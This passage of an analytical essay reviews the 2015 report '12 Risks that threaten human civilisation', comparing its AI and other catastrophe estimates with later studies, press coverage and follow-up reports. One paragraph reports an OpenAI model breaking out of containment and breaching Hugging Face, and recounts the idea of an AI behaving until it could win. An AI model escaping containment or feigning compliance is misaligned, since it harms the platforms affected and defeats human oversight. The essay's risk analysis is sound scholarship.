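Pamlin wrote on page 164 that it was "not even possible to simulate a simple version of AI". That is out of date. According to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), OpenAI described in September 2026 how it was using AI to speed up its AI research.

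AI now does some of the computer research that Armstrong's second step requires. Progress could still slow down in the way his endnote describes, so an intelligence explosion may not follow.

The race is no longer hypothetical either. Kahn reports that when OpenAI published that account, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of new dangers and called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules. This is roughly what the model predicts, since a developer that wants everyone to slow down still has a reason not to do so alone.

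The evidence on Armstrong's claims about control is mixed. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* mentions that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident supports his view that AI is hard to control, but it was also a small failure that people noticed, and he had expected an AI to behave until it could win. He might fairly answer that his argument concerns far more intelligent systems, but the years before they arrive can bring plenty of lesser harm and some warning.

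Armstrong's fourth step suggests that programmers would write down an AI's goals and leave something out. But developers now train language models on human writing and feedback, so the models can pick up a lot about human values without anyone listing them. A 2013 survey, one of the chapter's six events, had already called learning values the most promising long-term approach. The problem now is to find out what a model has learned.

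The chapter warned that software able to replace workers could cause mass unemployment and then economic collapse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm by worsening inequality and unemployment. The experts put the chance at 11% by late 2030, even if governments and organisations take pragmatic precautions. This is a forecast, so it doesn't show that the predicted job losses have begun.

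### How do later estimates compare?

The same study is the most thorough attempt so far to quantify a wide range of AI risks. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds using the Delphi method, which Beard and colleagues had recommended to the foundation. The experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new precautions.

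Dangerous capabilities came first at 21.5%. This category covers AI that could do mass harm, for example through deception or weapons development, because of misuse, an accident or goals that conflict with human ones. Cyberattacks and weapons followed at 21%, and competition between developers or states was at 16.6%. Armstrong's main worry, an AI with the wrong goals, is closest to "AI misalignment", which was at about 17% without new precautions and 9% with them.

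These numbers can't be compared directly with the much lower 0–10% over a century, because they include far less severe outcomes. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths, *or* more than $100 billion in losses, *or* civilisation-scale harm to things like privacy or democracy. A million deaths is 2,000 times smaller than the infinite threshold, and $100 billion in losses need not involve any deaths. Axios left out this distinction when it reported a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions".

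| Estimate | Harm | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | 2008 to 2100 | 5% |
| *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* | Two billion deaths, or an infinite impact | 100 years | 0–10% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Extinction | This century | about 3% |
| Forecasting tournaments | 800 million deaths | To 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) |

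The two tournament rows, which Saeri and colleagues cite for comparison, show how much the estimates depend on the definition of harm. Both the 21.5% and the 0.01–0.35% are for harm by 2030, but the death threshold for the second is 800 times as high. Spread evenly over a century, Pamlin's 10% would come to about 0.5% every five years, slightly above the top of the 0.01–0.35% range.

The Delphi study also has weaknesses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on financial losses because these are easier to estimate, and that the different thresholds may not be equally severe. Readers also can't add up the 24 probabilities, because one disaster could count under several headings. But the researchers published their definitions, data and margins of error, so others can check their work in a way they can't check endnote 627.

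The 3% and 5% estimates for extinction both fall within Pamlin's range, but this is weak evidence that the range is accurate, because it runs from zero to 10%.

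## How was it received, and what did later risk reports take from it?

Clive Cookson covered the report in the Financial Times article *Twelve ways the world could end* on 13 February 2015. A blogger at Residua, in a post also called *Twelve Ways the World Could End* (2015), noted that this was Friday the 13th and said the title smacked of the date.

Cookson quoted both authors and printed their estimates, which the Independent and the Guardian left out. But he printed only the probabilities of an infinite impact. He gave 0.0001% for a global pandemic and omitted the report's estimate of a 5% chance that one would kill two billion people. For nuclear war he gave 0.005% and again omitted its estimate of 5%. Anyone who read only the article could reasonably have concluded that both dangers were negligible.

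Armstrong told Cookson that anyone who put the risk of extinction below 5% would be "wildly overconfident". The published figures for risks other than AI add up to only about 0.14%, so nearly all of his 5% must come from AI or from the three risks that have no estimate. Unless he was thinking mainly of those three, he can't have taken the bottom of the 0–10% range for AI very seriously. Policymakers could not have learned this from the report itself.

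Cookson also disagreed with the choice of risks. He would have added a blast of radiation from space and a hostile alien civilisation, and suspected that both were more probable than a supervolcano. Pamlin and Armstrong had left out gamma-ray bursts because nobody could do anything about them, and had counted solar flares under global system collapse. Cookson's own summary of "unknown consequences" uses aliens as an example.

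### Was the list a ranking?

Several outlets treated the report's list as a ranking, with climate change at or near the top. The International Business Times wrote that climate change and nuclear war were "topping the list", and a photo caption called climate change the biggest threat. Grist's *12 ways you and everyone you know could die* counted down from bad governance at number 12 to climate change, the "top-rated risk", and called global system collapse a "mid-level threat". The Geological Society's *Not nice ways to go* (2015) called climate change the "lead threat".

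The list follows the report's four categories, and nuclear war comes second because it is a current risk. Pamlin and Armstrong numbered the list from 1 to 12, however, which makes it easy to misread as a ranking. Their probabilities give a different order. Leaving AI aside, nuclear war ranks fifth of eight for the probability of an infinite impact. It ties for first with climate change, pandemics and unknown consequences for the probability of crossing the infinite threshold, so the headlines were partly right, but only by coincidence.

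Pamlin and Armstrong selected risks for the size of the damage and for whether people could do anything about them. They put the chance of a supervolcano causing an infinite impact at about 1 in 3 million per century. Other outlets nevertheless called the twelve risks the "most likely" ways for civilisation to end. The Independent used the phrase in its headline, *The 12 terrifying ways researchers think human civilisation is most likely to end* (2015), and similar wording appears in Science Times' *12 ways the world could end according to Oxford University* (2015). Slashdot's *Oxford University Researchers List 12 Global Risks To Human Civilization*, from an anonymous contributor, made both errors.

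News coverage also contained smaller errors. The International Business Times reported a 10% chance of nuclear war within 100 years as the authors' finding, but *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* attributes that number to "some estimates". The newspaper also credited the whole list to "Oxford University scientists", although Pamlin worked for the foundation. The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* (2015) credited only the foundation.

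The Geological Society's article says that eruptions of the largest class, which eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, happen about once every 100,000 years. That is 0.1% per century, or 50 times the report's estimate for a supervolcano crossing the threshold. Both figures are for eruptions of the same size, so the report's estimate implies that only one in 50 would kill two billion people, although the article calls any of them "completely devastating".

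The Guardian concentrated on AI and nanotechnology, and connected the report to recent warnings about AI from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Brooks (2015) disagreed in *Nuclear armaments?*, a column for the New Statesman. He thought a short conversation with Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, would cure anyone's fear of a robot uprising. This is a poor argument against a risk over the next hundred years, and it has aged badly. But Brooks mentioned the report's ten recommendations, including the global risk organisation. Cookson, the Independent and the International Business Times quoted the report's call for action without naming any of the ten. Pamlin had told Cookson that he wanted to get policymakers talking, but most of this coverage gave them little to discuss beyond the list of risks.

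### Did anyone refine the numbers?

The project's next phase was supposed to refine the placeholder estimates, but it seems never to have produced a new table. In their 2019 review, Beard and colleagues still described an update as something the foundation might do one day. The foundation's newest report has no chapter on probabilities.

The foundation kept publishing on the subject. Szombatfalvy's preface calls the 2015 report a "Yearbook", which suggests that he expected more. The next was *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), mostly researchers at the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group. The foundation now calls the 2016 report the first in its series, and Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) also starts its list of editions in 2016. At the time, though, ScienceAlert described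 the 2016 report as an update of the previous year's.

The 2016 report was a very loose update. According to *These Are The Biggest Threats To The Future Of Humanity* (Davis, 2016), it looked at threats that could kill at least 10% of humanity and that the world might face within five years. In 2016, 10% was about 740 million people, well under half of the two billion in the 2015 report's infinite threshold, and five years is a twentieth of the earlier period. Because of these differences, the two reports couldn't have been compared line by line even if both had used percentages throughout. The 2016 report does discuss likelihood, and gives a pandemic like the one in 1918 a "higher likelihood" over the five years than an asteroid impact, for example.

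Later editions became collections of articles by outside experts. The 2017 edition also summarised what the world was doing about each risk, according to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2017* (2017), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) has a chapter on AI and shorter pieces on nanotechnology, quantum computing and black holes, but no separate chapter on probabilities. The 2022 edition also has a chapter on AI (Global Challenges Foundation, 2022). In *Anticipating 2024*, the foundation announced twelve essays for that year on how three groups of risks make each other worse.

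| Edition | Main risks besides AI | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Eleven, from climate change to bad governance | Own section, 0–10% |
| 2016 | Pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, geoengineering, asteroids, supervolcanoes, unknown risks | An emerging risk for the longer run |
| 2021 | Weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes | Own chapter |
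| 2022 | The same six | Own chapter |
| 2024 | Climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction | Not one of the three main themes |
| 2026 | Climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids | Military decision-making only |

The Global Challenges Foundation published both the 2015 and 2016 reports, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute, whom Pamlin and Armstrong thank for his help with the first, co-wrote the second. The overlap between the reports' lists is weaker evidence of influence, because almost everyone who writes about such dangers includes climate change and nuclear war. The entry for unknown risks in both lists is stronger evidence, because only one survey in the 2015 report's literature review had mentioned such a category. The 2016 report seems to have taken it either from the 2015 report or from the Oxford researchers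 behind both.

### AI as a cause of nuclear war

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, published in December 2025, covers AI very differently from Armstrong. The political scientist Denise Garcia writes about "decision support systems", AI that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. Such a system can fail in situations unlike its training data, or when an enemy feeds it false data. Commanders have less time to notice the mistake because the system works so fast, and they may trust it too much to check. Rival armies then adopt similar systems to keep up.

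In Garcia's worst case, countries connect AI to the command of their nuclear weapons. A false alarm could then start a war that nobody intended. This AI is dangerous because it is unreliable, whereas Armstrong feared a machine that was extremely good at pursuing the wrong goal. In the 2015 report's terms, Garcia's AI makes nuclear war more likely and isn't a separate route to extinction.

Garcia's subject is more concrete than his and allows more definite proposals, such as rules on human control and ways for armies to build confidence in each other. She reports that 165 countries voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and two voted against. Because hers is the only chapter on AI in the foundation's newest report, published in 2026, the report has no section on an AI escaping human control, the risk with the highest upper estimate in the 2015 report. It also has no chapter on pandemics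 or synthetic biology.

The chapter on asteroids comes closest to the refined estimates that Pamlin and Armstrong had promised, although astronomers made the estimates. On 29 January 2025, they gave the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, above the 1% at which the UN notifies all its members. The estimate rose to 3.1% as observations came in, then fell to 0.004% by 24 February.

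Szombatfalvy asked in 2015 how high a probability of catastrophe people would accept. For asteroids there is now a partial answer, a probability of impact at which governments start to pay attention. The 2026 report criticises the lack of a similar threshold for climate tipping points, where the risk is far higher.

### What happened to the Global Risk Organisation?

The last of the 2015 report's ten proposals was to "explore the possibility" of a Global Risk Organisation. Pamlin and Armstrong wanted it to coordinate probability estimates, early warnings, solutions and legal development, and to study how the risks affect each other. They suggested starting with a centre that would gather knowledge and draft proposals but have no power to carry them out.

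There is no sign that anyone founded the organisation. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, Szombatfalvy later started a large prize competition for new ways of making global decisions. The competition had the same aim but left the design of the institution to the entrants. The conclusion of the 2026 report still describes a lack of coordination between countries as a problem, but it doesn't mention the organisation. It describes partners working on narrower reforms, including a council for climate and nature, a UN commissioner for future generations, a treaty on autonomous weapons and changes to the UN Charter.

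Sebastian Farquhar, a co-author of the 2016 report, later led another report for the Future of Humanity Institute, based on interviews with experts. One of its suggestions was to build international teams to manage the risk of catastrophe, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*. This resembles the 2015 proposal, but the idea is too general to trace to the 2015 report.

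### Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave his own estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. An existential catastrophe is close enough to the 2015 report's "infinite impact" for a rough comparison. Ord gave most of his estimates as fractions, such as 1 in 30.

| Risk | 2015 report, infinite impact | Ord | Ord's figure divided by the 2015 figure |
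|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.01% (200 years) | 0.1% | 10 |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Synthetic biology (Ord: engineered pandemics) | 0.01% | 3.3% | 330 |
| Asteroid (Ord: asteroid or comet) | 0.00013% | 0.0001% | 0.8 |
| Supervolcano | 0.00003% | 0.01% | 330 |
| Unknown consequences (Ord: unforeseen human-made risks) | 0.1% | 3.3% | 33 |
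| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 10% | – |

The two tables agree on asteroids, where both could draw on the same astronomy. Ord is much more pessimistic about nearly every other risk. He warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, but that is far too little to explain a 330-fold gap. His total for all risks is 1 in 6, and his figure for AI is at the top of Pamlin's range.

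Ord is listed in the acknowledgements on the first page of the 2015 report, and he worked at the same institute as Armstrong. They could easily have influenced each other, but Ord's numbers are too different from the report's for him to have simply reused its table. His book is better evidence of how much careful people can disagree about these risks, even when they are colleagues.

### Governments and the World Economic Forum

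In 2024 the research organisation RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the US government. It covers six risks: nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, and AI. All six have counterparts on the 2015 list, but the overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the 2022 US law that called for the assessment had already given the first five, plus emerging technologies, as examples of catastrophic threats.

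Pamlin and Armstrong criticised the World Economic Forum on page 54 for measuring how people perceive risks, not how large the risks are. The criticism still applies to the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which rests on its Global Risks Perception Survey of more than 1,300 experts. Pamlin and Armstrong also noticed that the Forum's earlier reports picked up dangers likely within five years, but paid little or no attention to less probable and much larger ones, such as asteroids and AI. The 2026 report covers 2026, the years to 2028 and the decade to 2036, so it still stops about ten years ahead.

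The World Economic Forum is open about this limitation, as it was in 2015. Its managing director, Saadia Zahidi, writes in the preface to *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) that the report "does not offer predictions". *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation* has a similar weakness, because its figures for AI and unknown consequences come largely from an opinion survey. But that survey, by Sandberg and Bostrom, asked for the probability of a stated number of deaths, and events could in principle prove such estimates wrong.

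The World Economic Forum has a documented influence on *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation*, rather than the reverse. Pamlin and Armstrong's reviewers coded ten of the Forum's reports and included the Forum among their 19 organisations. The Forum has continued to use a perception survey, which doesn't suggest that it took their advice.
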